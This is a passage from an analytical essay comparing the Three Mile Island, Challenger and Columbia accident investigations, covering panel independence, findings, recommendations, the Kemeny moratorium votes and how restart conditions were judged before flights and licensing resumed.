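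Conflicts of interest among NASA's own investigators took longer to remove. On 25 February, more than three weeks after the accident, Gehman asked O'Keefe to remove from the investigation managers who had prepared or run Columbia's flight. Widnall recalled the message as "you just cannot investigate yourself". O'Keefe reassigned several people, and the two non-voting NASA officials on the Board went back to their normal jobs. On 6 March, O'Keefe (2003) wrote to Gehman that officials with no part in the mission or its flight readiness review would now lead NASA's three support teams.

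For its first few months, the Board kept many of its documents in a NASA database. The members found this unacceptable, and the Justice Department helped them set up a separate server. The Board could read everything that NASA's task force produced, but the task force could not read the Board's files. Still, about 270,000 of the 450,000 pages on the new server came from the task force. Board members sent NASA more than 600 written requests for information or action, and the member who signed a request could send it back if the answer was unsatisfactory. Such requests are a good way to obtain documents that investigators know to ask for, but they are less useful for finding documents that investigators do not suspect exist.

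One of the tools the Board used to link evidence to its investigation outline also stayed on NASA's computers, at the research centre that Hubbard directed. Only Board members and authorised staff could open the files. Nothing suggests that anyone abused the arrangement, but it shows how difficult it would have been to separate the Board completely from NASA.

### Whose confidence the panels won

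In 2003, Congress cared most about who had appointed the panel. Gordon was still calling NASA's role in appointing the Board "the original mistake" after the charter had been rewritten. The earlier commissions had an advantage because the president appointed them, although presidential appointment raises the same problem if the president's own decisions are in question. Members of Congress also took the Kemeny Commission's work seriously. According to the U.S. Congress record, Senator Hart called the hearing on its report the first joint hearing of the main nuclear safety committees of the House and Senate.

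NASA's employees had their own reasons to trust the Columbia Board, including its confidentiality and its members' technical knowledge. Another was the presence of an astronaut, Michael Bloomfield, who joined to represent the Astronaut Office after the other NASA officials left. Outsiders could see the same secrecy and familiarity as signs that the Board was too close to NASA. Congress wanted to read the interviews, but witnesses wanted assurance that it would not, so the Board could not fully satisfy both.

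O'Keefe committed NASA to accepting the Board's conclusions before the Board had reached any. Warwick's *Move to avoid repeat of criticism of 1986 Challenger inquiry* quotes him as saying, "There will be no competing opinions." This made it harder for the agency to dispute the findings later, though he did not promise to carry out every recommendation.

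## How an inquiry turns a disaster into a short list of fixes

Each of the three American panels had to find the proximate cause of its accident, ask why people and organisations had let it happen, and then choose what to recommend. The members left out some of what they learned because they could not prove it, thought it lay outside their mandate or could not agree on a remedy.

### Finding the proximate cause

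The Rogers Commission started with film of the launch. Black smoke puffed from a joint in the right-hand booster less than a second after ignition, and flame appeared near the same place about a minute later. Salvage crews recovered pieces of the booster with a hole burned through that joint. The commission ruled out the external tank, the main engines and the payload.

The investigators still had to explain why the joint failed on this flight after 24 earlier flights had returned safely. When a booster ignites, the joint flexes and the O-ring must spring outwards quickly to keep the gap sealed. At a televised hearing on 11 February 1986, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp and dropped it into a glass of ice water. When he took it out and released the clamp, the rubber did not spring back for several seconds. In his memoir, *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988),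 he credits the idea to Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, who had asked him what cold does to rubber.

The demonstration took less than a minute on television, but it proved only that cold rubber is slow to regain its shape. The commission had better evidence in its report. In laboratory tests, a compressed O-ring at 75 degrees Fahrenheit returned to its shape five times as fast as one at 30 degrees. The members also compared temperatures across all earlier flights, with and without O-ring damage. Only four of the 21 launches at 61 degrees or warmer had damaged O-rings, but every colder launch did. The flights with damage did not show this pattern on their own, because damage had occurred on warm days as well as cold ones. It was 36 degrees when Challenger took off. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol had done this simple analysis beforehand.

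The Columbia Board faced more disbelief. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, told reporters in the first week that he doubted a piece of light foam could have destroyed the orbiter. Sensor readings and the pattern of melted metal on the debris suggested a hole in the front edge of the left wing, but many engineers still doubted that foam could have made it. Board member Scott Hubbard therefore oversaw tests in Texas. On 7 July 2003, a gas gun fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at about 530 miles per hour into a wing panel that had flown on another shuttle. The foam knocked a hole about 16 inches across in the panel.

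The test was a single shot at one used panel, and a shot at a different panel a month earlier had only cracked it. The Board could confidently name foam as the physical cause because the test agreed with the sensor data and the debris. Like Feynman's ice water demonstration, the test mainly persuaded people who had not followed the rest of the evidence.

At Three Mile Island, investigators soon knew about the stuck valve and the operators' mistake. In *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, a speech given three days after the report came out, Kemeny (1979) recalled that early accounts blamed the operators and that his commission at first agreed. The NRC's own investigators concluded that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their procedures.

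### From operator error to the organisation

The operators' testimony changed the direction of the inquiry. At the commission's first hearing with sworn witnesses, the operators and their supervisors all testified that nobody had prepared them for anything like this accident, and they held to this under hard questioning. The staff then found that the simulator used for training could not reproduce the accident.

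The operators had been watching the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. They had been trained not to let it fill up. But if water boils in the reactor, steam can push up the water level in the pressurizer while the reactor is losing water. The operators saw the level rising and cut back the water that the core needed.

Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had made the same mistake in September 1977. Their reactor was not seriously damaged, because they noticed the stuck valve after 20 minutes and were running at less than ten per cent power. An engineer named Dunn at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the steam system, understood what had happened, and 13 months before Three Mile Island he wrote a memo urging the company to warn operators to keep the water running. The training department worried that too much water might damage equipment,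 and sent the memo to another department, which was busy with new NRC regulations. The heads of the two departments later discussed it at a coffee machine. One remembered saying that Dunn was right, but the other thought he had heard that there was no problem. According to Kemeny, the new instructions went out two weeks after the accident.

The NRC had missed the same warning. One of its inspectors pressed his superiors about Davis-Besse for about five months without success, then went to two of the agency's five commissioners a week before the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also found, in its *Commission Findings*, that under the agency's rules NRC staff closely reviewed only parts labelled "safety-related". The relief valve that stuck open did not have this label because a second valve behind it could close the line, and the second valve did not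 have it because the relief valve was in front of it.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the operators' mistakes were decisive but were not the fundamental cause. Its members were convinced that such an accident was "eventually inevitable" given the poor training, confusing procedures, ignored warnings and badly designed control room.

The Rogers Commission found that NASA and Thiokol had known of problems with the joint for years and had come to accept the damage because each shuttle returned safely. The Columbia Board found that NASA had similarly grown used to foam striking the orbiter. During Columbia's last flight, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damaged area from outside NASA, without success.

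The further a panel moves from the physical event, the more it has to infer, and one member of the Kemeny Commission thought his panel had inferred too much. *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* argues that the commission had examined one accident and a few similar incidents, had questioned almost nobody from the rest of the industry, and could examine only actions, not "attitudes". Pigford also thought the focus on people had obscured the containment building's important success in protecting the public despite the operators' errors.

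Pigford had a fair point about the industry, and the commission partly conceded it by limiting its main conclusion to companies like those it had investigated. His objection is weaker against the findings on the NRC. The agency licensed every commercial reactor in the country, so a fault in how it handled warnings or labelled valves was unlikely to affect only one plant.

### What went on the three lists

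Kemeny counted 44 recommendations in his commission's report. Thirty-six were unanimous, and none of the others had more than one vote against it. The table sorts the three panels' recommendations roughly by subject, since an engineering change usually needs a managerial decision too.

| | Kemeny Commission | Rogers Commission | Columbia Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 44, in seven groups | 9 | 29 |
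| Mainly technical | One group, on equipment and accident studies | 3: booster joint, landing safety, crew escape | 23, including foam, wing panels, cameras, wiring and records |
| Mainly organisational | Six groups: the NRC, the utility and its suppliers, training, health, emergency plans, public information | 4: management, safety office, communications, flight rate | 6: schedule, managers' training, technical authority, safety office, integration office, plan for reorganisation |
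| Mixed | None | 2: review of critical parts, maintenance | None |
| Restart conditions | 3, applying to each new licence | None marked separately | 15 |

The Columbia Board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam, yet about four-fifths of its recommendations were technical. That share understates the importance of the organisational recommendations, because one of them could require far more change than several technical ones. For example, the Board wanted a technical authority, independent of the shuttle program, to control the engineering requirements and decide on any exceptions. At the time, the managers responsible for the launch schedule could also waive requirements that threatened to delay a launch.

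That authority was not a restart condition. Of the Board's 15 conditions, 12 were technical, such as reducing foam loss and finding ways to inspect and repair the shuttle in orbit. The other three required a flight schedule that matched NASA's resources, emergency training for the managers who ran missions, and a detailed plan for the reorganisation. NASA had to finish the plan before it flew, but could carry it out afterwards. Other recommendations had later deadlines or none. For instance, the Board said NASA should recertify the whole vehicle if it wanted to fly the shuttle beyond 2010.

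This division made sense because NASA could redesign part of a fuel tank in two years and test the result, but a new authority might need longer to win the respect of the engineers it supervised. Still, the arrangement gave NASA a much stronger incentive to write the plan than to carry it out. In a supplement to the report, Board member Brigadier General Duane Deal doubted that NASA, which had ignored strong recommendations before, would act on points the Board had classed as mere observations. He wanted to turn some of them into recommendations.

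Some of the Kemeny Commission's recommendations depended on each other, which created a different problem. The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners because no one seemed to be running the agency. Members worried that one person might be too friendly to the industry, so they also recommended a permanent outside committee to monitor the agency and the industry and report to the president and Congress. Kemeny said at the hearing on the report (U.S. Congress, *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident*, 1980) that the members would not have accepted one without the other. But they could not require Congress to adopt both or neither.

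### The vote on new construction permits

The Kemeny Commission's hardest decision was whether to recommend a temporary halt to new construction permits. It considered three proposals in October 1979:

- The permit proposal would have stopped new permits until the main investigations were complete and the president and Congress had had "an adequate opportunity" to consider the recommendations.
- The siting proposal would have barred permits that conflicted with the commission's advice to build new plants, as far as possible, away from concentrations of population.
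- The two-year proposal would have stopped new permits for two years, whatever happened in the meantime.

A proposal needed seven votes from the twelve members, and none got them.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Kemeny's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 6 | 4 | 2 | For |
| Siting | 6 | 3 | 3 | Abstained |
| Two-year | 4 | 8 voted against or abstained | | For |

Two of the proposals would have passed under a simple majority of those voting. Eight members supported at least one of the three, but no single proposal won the seven votes required. Carolyn Lewis, a journalism professor on the commission, complained to Congress that the members had drawn up the rules late. Kemeny replied that he had first proposed an eight-vote rule on 14 August, and that the members had unanimously lowered the threshold to seven at their final meeting. He had wanted enough agreement for people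 to listen to the recommendations. Jonathan Bingham, a congressman from New York, pointed out that the House, the Senate and the Supreme Court all made decisions under easier rules.

In *Supplemental View by John G. Kemeny*, Kemeny (1979) wrote that he had voted for the permit proposal and for a stronger version, and that he very much regretted the permit proposal's failure. By contrast, Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reported that the moratorium failed only because Kemeny, who had backed other versions, "inexplicably abstained on the final ballot".

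Both accounts have a basis in fact, because they concern different votes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island met the day after the siting vote, and its transcript, *Commission Hearing* (1979), opens with Kemeny's anger at a leak. Diane Sawyer of CBS had called him at 10:30 the previous night. She had heard that a moratorium had won six votes and failed because Kemeny, Anne Trunk and the sociologist Cora Marrett abstained. Kemeny did not deny it. Lewis told him that this had been the crucial vote and that he had blocked the moratorium. Kemeny asked why it was more crucial than the vote on the original proposal, for which he had argued harder than for anything else.

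*Time* was right that Kemeny abstained on a proposal that needed one more vote, but Trunk or Marrett could also have supplied that vote. "Final ballot" is probably wrong, since Kemeny described the two-year proposal as the third of three, and Pigford wrote that the commission rejected the moratorium by eight to four in its "final consideration". Kemeny voted for a moratorium in the eight-to-four vote.

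Kemeny also had a reason for abstaining, though Time could hardly have known it because the members had promised not to discuss their decisions until 30 October. He then told Congress that, under the siting proposal, the existing NRC could have announced a new siting policy and ended the moratorium itself, and he had no confidence in the agency. His supplemental view is accurate but omits his abstention.

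Other members disagreed about how a halt would end. Harry McPherson, a Washington lawyer, voted against the permit proposal because he did not know whether an "adequate opportunity" meant next month or three years. He thought the two-year version was no better, since Congress might do nothing for two years and the only result would be delay. He had written the siting proposal, and told Kemeny he wished he had known in time to talk him out of abstaining. Marrett abstained partly because nobody had settled what "remote" would mean in different parts of the country. Patrick Haggerty, the retired president of Texas Instruments, opposed all three proposals because the commission had examined one plant and had no facts on which to condemn a whole industry.

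Haggerty instead drafted a recommendation that won unanimous support. Before issuing any new construction permit or operating licence, the NRC should check that the plant included the new safety improvements, that the company met higher standards for running it, including for operator training, and that the state and local emergency plans had been approved. These were restart conditions, although the commission did not use the term. They went further than the failed moratorium proposals in one respect, because they covered operating licences as well as construction. Theodore Taylor, a Princeton professor who had voted for every version of the moratorium, told Congress that the recommendation was effectively a moratorium too. McPherson replied that some absent members did not think they had voted for one.

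Kemeny called this perhaps the commission's most important recommendation. But it left the NRC to judge whether each applicant had met the conditions, and he had refused to trust that agency with the siting proposal. He recognised the problem and hoped that Congress would give the recommendation force. Udall's congressional subcommittee had put off writing a nuclear policy bill until it saw the report, and the moratorium was the main issue it had to settle.

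### What the panels left off

Because of its charge, the Kemeny Commission did not decide whether the country should continue with nuclear power or study the cost or safety of the alternatives. *Supplemental View by Russell W. Peterson* objected that the members had also treated the disposal of the damaged reactor's waste as outside their assignment, and had never exposed their work to a technically qualified critic of nuclear safety. Peterson thought that the commission and its staff shared some of the complacency they criticised in the NRC. Babbitt, then governor of Arizona, called the report strong and lucid in *Supplemental View by Bruce Babbitt*, but thought it had not settled who should be allowed to run a nuclear plant.

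Others noticed that the licensing conditions did little for people who already lived near one of the 72 reactors then running. Peter Kostmayer, a congressman from Pennsylvania, asked what assurance these residents had that they were safe. The commission recommended regular reviews of existing licence holders, but proposed no deadline after which a plant that had failed to improve would have to close.

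In its chapter on schedule pressure, the Rogers Commission described NASA's effort to reach 24 flights a year. It recommended a flight rate that matched the agency's resources and an end to the country's reliance on a single launch vehicle. The commission looked for the source of the pressure mainly inside NASA. There were rumours that somebody outside the agency had pushed for the Challenger launch, but the officials who made the decision all denied this under oath, and the commission concluded that there had been no outside pressure to launch. It made no recommendation about how the White House and Congress had come to expect so many flights from so few shuttles.

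The Columbia Board traced the schedule pressure before Columbia's last flight to a February 2004 deadline for launching a section of the International Space Station. It also criticised the White House and Congress for years of tight budgets and changing goals, but it addressed its 29 recommendations to NASA, which could not set its own budget.

The Board treated the shuttle's future the same way. It thought the original design carried so much risk that the country should replace the shuttle as soon as possible as its main way of carrying people into orbit, though it did not consider the shuttle inherently unsafe. It also blamed national leaders for failing to develop a replacement and for never giving NASA a compelling reason to send people into space. None of these conclusions, which were probably the Board's most far-reaching, became a numbered recommendation.

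Feynman's dissent from the Rogers report concerned how much risk NASA admitted. In an appendix, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100, while managers put it as low as one in 100,000, or one loss in 300 years of daily flights. He also attacked NASA's claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three because hot gas had once burned only a third of the way through a ring. He argued that the rings were not designed to burn, so any burning meant that something was wrong. None of the report's nine recommendations required NASA to publish a realistic estimate of the risk.

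Feynman said he had to threaten to remove his name from the report to be sure the appendix would appear as he wrote it. He also opposed a proposed tenth recommendation, that the government and the nation should continue to support NASA, because the commission had not studied that question. The other members moved the sentence to the end of the report as a concluding thought.

### Whether such reports contain a disaster

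In *Overflow and Containment in the Aftermath of Disaster* (2007), the sociologist of science Stephen Hilgartner argues that a disaster disrupts the usual story that experts have a danger under control, and awkward questions then spread well beyond the event. In his account, official investigations help contain these questions by settling what happened, who was responsible and which problems need fixing, so that people can regard the rest of the system as sound.

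Andrew Brown made a similar argument in *Authoritative Sensemaking in a Public Inquiry Report* (2004). He studied the Scottish judge Lord Cullen's report on the 1988 explosion and fire at the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Brown treated the report as a persuasive story told with a judge's authority. He argued that such reports take the politics out of a disaster, defend the legitimacy of institutions and calm people by exaggerating how far anyone can control such dangers.

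This theory is hard to disprove, because a mild report contains a disaster by reassuring people, and a harsh one might do so by showing that the system can criticise itself. Cullen's report was harsh about both the platform's operator and the government's inspectors. He made 106 recommendations, including taking offshore safety away from the department that also promoted oil production, and the government accepted all of them. Even if the report did contain the disaster, it also led to substantial reform.

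It is easier to check the narrower claim that a panel may raise a problem in its findings and then recommend a fix much smaller than the problem. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts congressman who had written a House proposal for a moratorium, accused the Kemeny Commission of this. He told the members that they had concluded "with a whimper and not a bang", and compared their approach to repairing a dangerous car while it was still moving.

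The consumer advocate Ralph Nader made the fullest case at the time in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*. He quoted the commission's own warning that improvements would not work if unchanged organisations carried them out in a "business as usual" atmosphere, and he thought this logically required a moratorium until the changes were in place. He also thought the members had read their charge too narrowly, since Carter had asked for whatever recommendations their findings justified. He distrusted the neat division between people and equipment because some machines place an unrealistic burden on their operators. The commission had also passed over ways for citizens to challenge the NRC, such as public funding for participants in its proceedings and protection for whistleblowers.

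Nader was less convincing about Kemeny. Citing "reliable sources", he wrote that the chairman had preferred avoiding the moratorium to negotiating a compromise. According to the commission's transcript, Kemeny told the other members that he had pushed hard for the permit proposal, and none of them contradicted him. He may still have been a poor negotiator, since McPherson learned only during the vote that Kemeny was abstaining.

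Haggerty's defence of staying within what the commission had examined begins to answer these critics. A panel that keeps to its evidence is harder to dismiss, and a list of specific changes gives an agency something to do and Congress something to check. It is easier to establish whether a utility has an approved emergency plan than whether its attitudes have changed, and Pigford doubted that any rule could change them. Tama's research on a larger number of American commissions also suggests that panels with narrower mandates have more of their advice adopted.

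This is a good argument for specific recommendations, but a weaker one for leaving out the subjects that the panels themselves thought most important. The Columbia Board could have recommended that the White House and Congress agree on a date for replacing the shuttle, which would have been as specific as its advice on wiring. The president and Congress might well have ignored it, but they would have had to do so in public, as NASA would have if it had skipped one of the 29 recommendations the Board did make.

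## Who decides that the program may restart

A commission may attach conditions to a restart, but it has usually disbanded before anyone has to judge whether the program meets them, so someone else must decide. The operator can certify its own work, a regulator can approve it, or a second outside panel can check it. NASA had no outside regulator for the shuttle, so it made the decision itself after both shuttle accidents, with advice from outside panels. The NRC decided whether the reactors could restart, but the Kemeny Commission had just found the NRC badly run, so the agency was judging its own fixes as well as the utilities'.

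The conditions determine the restart date if the program resumes when the work is finished, but if officials choose a date first, the people doing the work have a reason to interpret each condition in whatever way lets them finish on time.

### Carter's six months

Carter (1979) said in his 7 December remarks, *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, that he agreed with "the letter and the spirit and the intent" of the Kemeny recommendations. He put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of emergency planning outside the plants and told the NRC to speed up its program of placing a resident inspector at every reactor site. He also asked federal agencies to carry out nearly all of the other recommendations.

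He followed the commission's plan for the NRC itself less closely. He kept the five commissioners and proposed to strengthen their chairman, instead of putting one administrator in charge. He also promised an advisory committee in place of the permanent outside one. *Executive Order 12202* (Carter, 1980) gave it a term of a little over six months, ending on 30 September 1980.

Carter said the country did not have the luxury of "imposing a lengthy moratorium" on nuclear power. Militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran a month earlier, and he pointed to the danger of depending on imported oil. He said one nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels of oil a day.

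The NRC had already announced that it would stop issuing licences and construction permits while it reformed itself. Carter endorsed the pause but urged the agency to finish within six months and then resume licensing promptly. He could not order it to do so because the NRC is independent by law.

The Kemeny report gave no date, so Carter chose the six-month limit himself. He did not justify it by the time needed to retrain operators or approve emergency plans. The commission's split over a moratorium probably made the limit easier to defend, since nobody could accuse him of overruling a recommendation to halt construction.

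### The moratorium votes in Congress

Congress had been more supportive of a halt in the weeks after the accident. In May 1979 the House Interior Committee approved a six-month moratorium on construction permits by 23 votes to 7, over the objections of its chairman, Morris Udall, according to NZPA's *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants*. The committee also voted to keep new reactors from operating until the federal government had approved an emergency plan for the area. The Speaker, Thomas O'Neill, thought the full House would probably agree.

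The Senate voted first, on 17 July, on a proposal by Gary Hart and Edward Kennedy to halt construction permits for six months from January 1980. The halt was meant to give the Kemeny Commission time to investigate and the administration time to act on its advice. The proposal lost by 35 votes to 57, according to the League of Conservation Voters (1979), an environmental group that scores members of Congress on their votes.

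The House rejected Edward Markey's amendment by 254 to 135 on 29 November, a month after the Kemeny report came out. The amendment would have stopped new construction permits for six months, and Markey argued that the government should first carry out all the commission's reforms. The Carter administration opposed both proposals.

Environmental groups lobbied hard for the Markey amendment, although the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979) acknowledged that it was partly symbolic. The NRC had already stopped issuing permits, and the amendment would have affected eight plants at most. Carter's statement came eight days after the vote. He and Markey both chose a six-month pause, which Markey meant as a minimum and Carter as a maximum.

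It is hard to say whether the report cost Markey votes. His opponents could point out that even a severe panel had not asked for a moratorium. But the Senate had rejected a moratorium before the report came out, and by November many members may have been thinking about Iran.

### The first licences after the pause

The nuclear industry also disliked the NRC's pause. In *Reaction to the NRC's Announcement of A Licensing Freeze*, Carl Walske, president of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, argued that the pause threatened an open-ended delay and that the Kemeny Commission had rejected a moratorium for this reason. Harry McPherson had raised that objection, but half of the Kemeny Commission's members had voted for a halt with no fixed end.

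Early in 1980 a woman in California who had written to Carter in support of a moratorium received a reply from Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor licensing office. He told her that the staff were preparing an action plan that would list the precise changes the agency required, with criteria and deadlines. The NRC hoped to have approved requirements ready for the utilities soon after 15 February. Denton also mentioned the electricity the country would lose if nearly finished plants were not licensed on time, and said the agency was trying to avoid unnecessary delays.

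The agency restarted licensing before it finished the plan. On 19 February its chairman, John Ahearne, asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of experts, whether a shorter list of requirements for plants about to receive operating licences was "necessary and sufficient". Ten days later the agency licensed the Tennessee Valley Authority to load fuel and run low-power tests at a new reactor, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Sequoyah Nuclear Plant, Unit 1* (1980) records. On 6 March the committee and the commissioners were still discussing what Ahearne's phrase meant. The committee answered on 11 March in *ACRS Report on Near-Term Operating License Items from Draft 3 of NUREG-0660* (1980), when the action plan was in its third draft.

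This sequence is defensible. A reactor on low-power tests produces little heat and builds up little radioactive material, so a regulator can reasonably require less before allowing them. The NRC did not grant a full-power licence until August, about two months after Carter's limit had passed. If the agency rushed to meet the limit, it did so mainly at the low-power stage.

The NRC could also treat plants differently. Denton wrote that Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1 would stay shut until the agency had held a public hearing and issued an order. Carter's limit did not change that. A regulator with this power can let a national program resume while still refusing a particular operator. A commission cannot do this, and a president could not easily do it.

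Permission to build did not revive demand, and American utilities ordered no new reactors for the rest of the century.

### Challenger: NASA answers for itself

The Rogers Commission did not mark any of its recommendations as restart conditions, so NASA had to decide which changes to make before the next flight. On 9 June 1986, three days after the date of the commission's report, NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, called the recommendations reasonable but would not yet commit to any of them. He refused to say whether NASA would restrict landings at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida or set up a safety review office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fletcher Pledges NASA to Make Technical, Managerial Reforms* (1986).

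In a letter of 13 June, reproduced in NASA's *Actions to Implement the Recommendations of the Presidential Commission* (1986), Reagan told Fletcher to carry out the recommendations as soon as possible. NASA sent its plan on 14 July.

A year after the commission reported, NASA published a final account of its response, *Implementation of the Recommendations*, in which its managers said that the new booster design had eliminated the weakness behind the accident. The account covers the nine recommendations and then other work that NASA considered necessary for a safe return to flight. This second list amounted to restart conditions that the operator had written for itself. This was not necessarily bad, since NASA's engineers knew of hazards that a four-month inquiry into one accident could not have covered. But NASA could change its own list without explaining the change to anyone.

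Two outside bodies checked parts of the work, one of them the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO's *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987), published that October, counted 39 recommendations where the commission had numbered nine, and found that NASA "has addressed or is addressing the intent" of them all. This was a generous test, because a task that NASA had only begun could pass it. GAO did note that NASA still had no criteria for deciding when landing conditions at Kennedy were acceptable. Until it had them, NASA planned to land shuttles at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

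The other check was narrower but more detailed. The Rogers Commission had wanted independent experts to oversee the booster redesign, and the National Research Council, part of the national academies of science and engineering, convened a panel under H. Guyford Stever, a former presidential science adviser. *Collected reports of the Panel on Technical Evaluation of NASA's Redesign* (Stever, 1988) contains the panel's eight reports to Fletcher. Because the panel followed the tests as they happened, it could raise objections while NASA still had time to change the design. The National Research Council (1988) sent the seventh report, on the testing before the flight, on 9 September, and Discovery launched with five astronauts on 29 September.

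Stever's panel reported to the official who would decide whether to fly, but had no power to stop a launch. It reviewed the boosters, and no comparable panel monitored the changes in NASA's management.

The commission's report affected the launch date only in that nobody could fly until NASA had fixed the joint. In October 1986 NASA announced a launch for February 1988, then postponed it by seven months as the booster work ran late. The progress of the repairs seems to have determined the date, at least more than it did after Columbia.

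### Columbia: a panel to mark the conditions

In June 2003, ten weeks before the Columbia Board finished its report, NASA chose two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to lead an outside assessment of its preparations for flight. Their 26-member panel, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), was to judge whether NASA had met the Board's 15 restart conditions.

At the end of June 2005, with a launch window opening on 13 July, the panel announced that NASA had fully met the intent of 12 conditions and had not met the other three. The three unmet conditions all concerned the chain of events that had destroyed Columbia. Astronomy listed them as stopping ice and foam debris, toughening the orbiter against impacts, and finding a way to make repairs in orbit.

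To reduce debris, engineers had removed the section of foam that struck Columbia's wing, changed how workers applied foam by hand, and added heaters to prevent ice. But the tank could still shed pieces large enough to cripple an orbiter. The Return to Flight Task Group attributed part of the problem to the limit on debris size NASA had given the tank's engineers. After the engineers had worked hard to meet that limit, NASA discovered that the orbiter could not withstand pieces that large.

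NASA had dropped its long-term plan to toughen the orbiter after President George W. Bush decided to retire the shuttle by 2010. The panel found that almost every repair method had limitations, because nobody had designed the heat protection to be repaired in space. As a last resort, the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait at the International Space Station for a rescue flight.

The panel's members softened the verdict. They thought NASA's progress against debris made a repair method less urgent, the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported. This argument is not wholly convincing, because NASA had not met the debris condition.

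The members also judged the conditions by their intent, which was sometimes stricter than the wording. The Board had asked NASA to initiate an aggressive program to eliminate debris, and NASA had initiated one, so a lenient examiner could have judged the condition met. The Board's members might have known best what they had meant, but the Board no longer existed as a body that could rule on the matter.

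Stafford and Covey's panel had no authority to decide whether the shuttle would fly. Its members wrote that they "can not, and will not" judge the safety of the next flight because that was NASA's responsibility. They added that the unmet conditions did not mean the shuttle was unsafe. According to SpaceNews, the decision therefore fell to Michael Griffin, who had replaced O'Keefe as administrator that spring.

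NASA's launch window opened about two weeks after the panel's verdict, which left little time for anyone to argue with the decision. The panel had hoped to report a month before the launch, according to Spaceflight Now, but had to wait while NASA analysed the danger from ice shaken off the tank. The engineers could not measure this danger precisely, and senior managers accepted the risk.

### Fourteen launch dates

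Seven members of the panel finished a separate criticism before the flight. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) argued that assessing the conditions one at a time gave too favourable an impression. They thought the work as a whole had lacked leadership and blamed much of this on the way NASA chose its launch dates.

By their record, NASA worked towards 14 different dates between the accident and the flight. The table gives some of them.

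| NASA adopted this target on | Target launch date | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2003 | 21 July 2003 | 4.9 |
| 22 May 2003 | 18 December 2003 | 7.0 |
| 29 July 2003 | 11 March 2004 | 7.5 |
| 6 October 2003 | 12 September 2004 | 11.4 |
| 9 March 2004 | 6 March 2005 | 12.1 |
| 29 October 2004 | 12 May 2005 | 6.5 |
| 29 April 2005 | 13 July 2005 | 2.5 |

NASA set a March 2004 target for resuming shuttle flights four weeks before the Columbia Board published its full list of conditions on 26 August 2003. It kept that target for nearly six weeks afterward.

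The short horizons affected what the engineers built. They kept choosing whatever they could finish in a few months, then had more than two years in which they could have done something better. Crippen and colleagues gave several examples:

- NASA decided against fitting a heater to a fuel-tank pipe where ice might form, despite evidence that the tank might need one, and used a simpler device. It later had to bring the shuttle back from the launch pad to install the heater.
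- Managers chose a sensor system for inspecting the orbiter before anyone had determined how small a hole it needed to find. Two weeks before the launch, the document setting out the system's requirements still had blanks in it.
- The program kept one tile-repair material because it would be available soon, and not because anybody thought it was the best.

NASA sometimes stopped treating a task as mandatory when it was going to be late. The program had required in-orbit repair until it became clear that the work would not be ready, and then decided that the first flight could go without it. "Best effort" became a common phrase in meetings. At a design review in February 2005, a senior manager said, "Items don't have to be certified to fly", and nobody contradicted him.

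These members also described how NASA had tried to satisfy the panel itself. The files it submitted to prove it had met a condition were often bulky and disorganised, with slides in place of engineering reports. NASA staff sometimes sent them early, apparently to find out what it would take to pass. Any outside panel that relies on the operator's paperwork has this problem, and a known list of conditions makes it worse because the operator can concentrate on the list.

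The whole panel had nevertheless agreed that NASA had met the requirement to match its flight schedule to its resources. It reasoned that new tools and procedures should prevent undue schedule pressure in future. Seven of its members thought that the same kind of pressure had distorted the previous two years of work. Both judgements could be right, because the new procedures might work better once flights were regular. But the seven had better evidence, since they were describing what NASA had done under pressure, while the panel was predicting what it would do.

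Crippen and colleagues thought O'Keefe's promise to accept all the Board's advice might have been a mistake, even if the circumstances had made it necessary. NASA had never compared the Board's list with the other hazards it was tracking, so it could not tell whether the $1.5 billion or more it spent had bought the largest reduction in risk. They thought NASA should have openly admitted which conditions it could not meet, instead of simply trying to meet every one before flying. Research on repairs, for instance, should have delayed the launch only if NASA was unwilling to risk lives without it.

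They acknowledged that they were writing with hindsight, and 19 members did not sign. Still, their account fits the panel's own finding about the debris limit, which NASA had given the tank's engineers before it knew what the orbiter could survive.

*Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work* reports that Griffin asked the panel to include its members' individual comments, and he deserves credit for that. But the panel did not publish its full report until 17 August 2005, three weeks after the launch. The public knew before the launch, when it could still object, that three conditions were unmet, but only afterward learned how NASA had gone about meeting the others.

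### The foam in July 2005

Discovery launched on 26 July 2005. About two minutes into the flight, a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound broke off the tank. It came from a long ramp that shielded cables and pipes from the airflow. Engineers had left the ramp in place when they modified the tank. The piece missed the orbiter, but NASA announced the next day that it would not launch another shuttle until it had dealt with the problem.

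The Stafford-Covey panel had been right about the most important condition. A month earlier it had written that the tank would always shed debris, perhaps in pieces large enough to do significant damage. NASA flew anyway. The tank did shed foam, and this time NASA was lucky in where it went. If the panel had been able to refuse permission, the flight would have waited.

Covey did not draw that conclusion. He pointed out after the landing that the crew had been able to check the orbiter's heat protection in space for the first time, which removed many of the doubts that had surrounded Columbia's last flight. His view has some merit. NASA learned about the ramp by flying, and a panel with a veto might have grounded the shuttle indefinitely over a condition that no version of the tank could fully meet. But learning about the ramp this way also put seven astronauts at risk.

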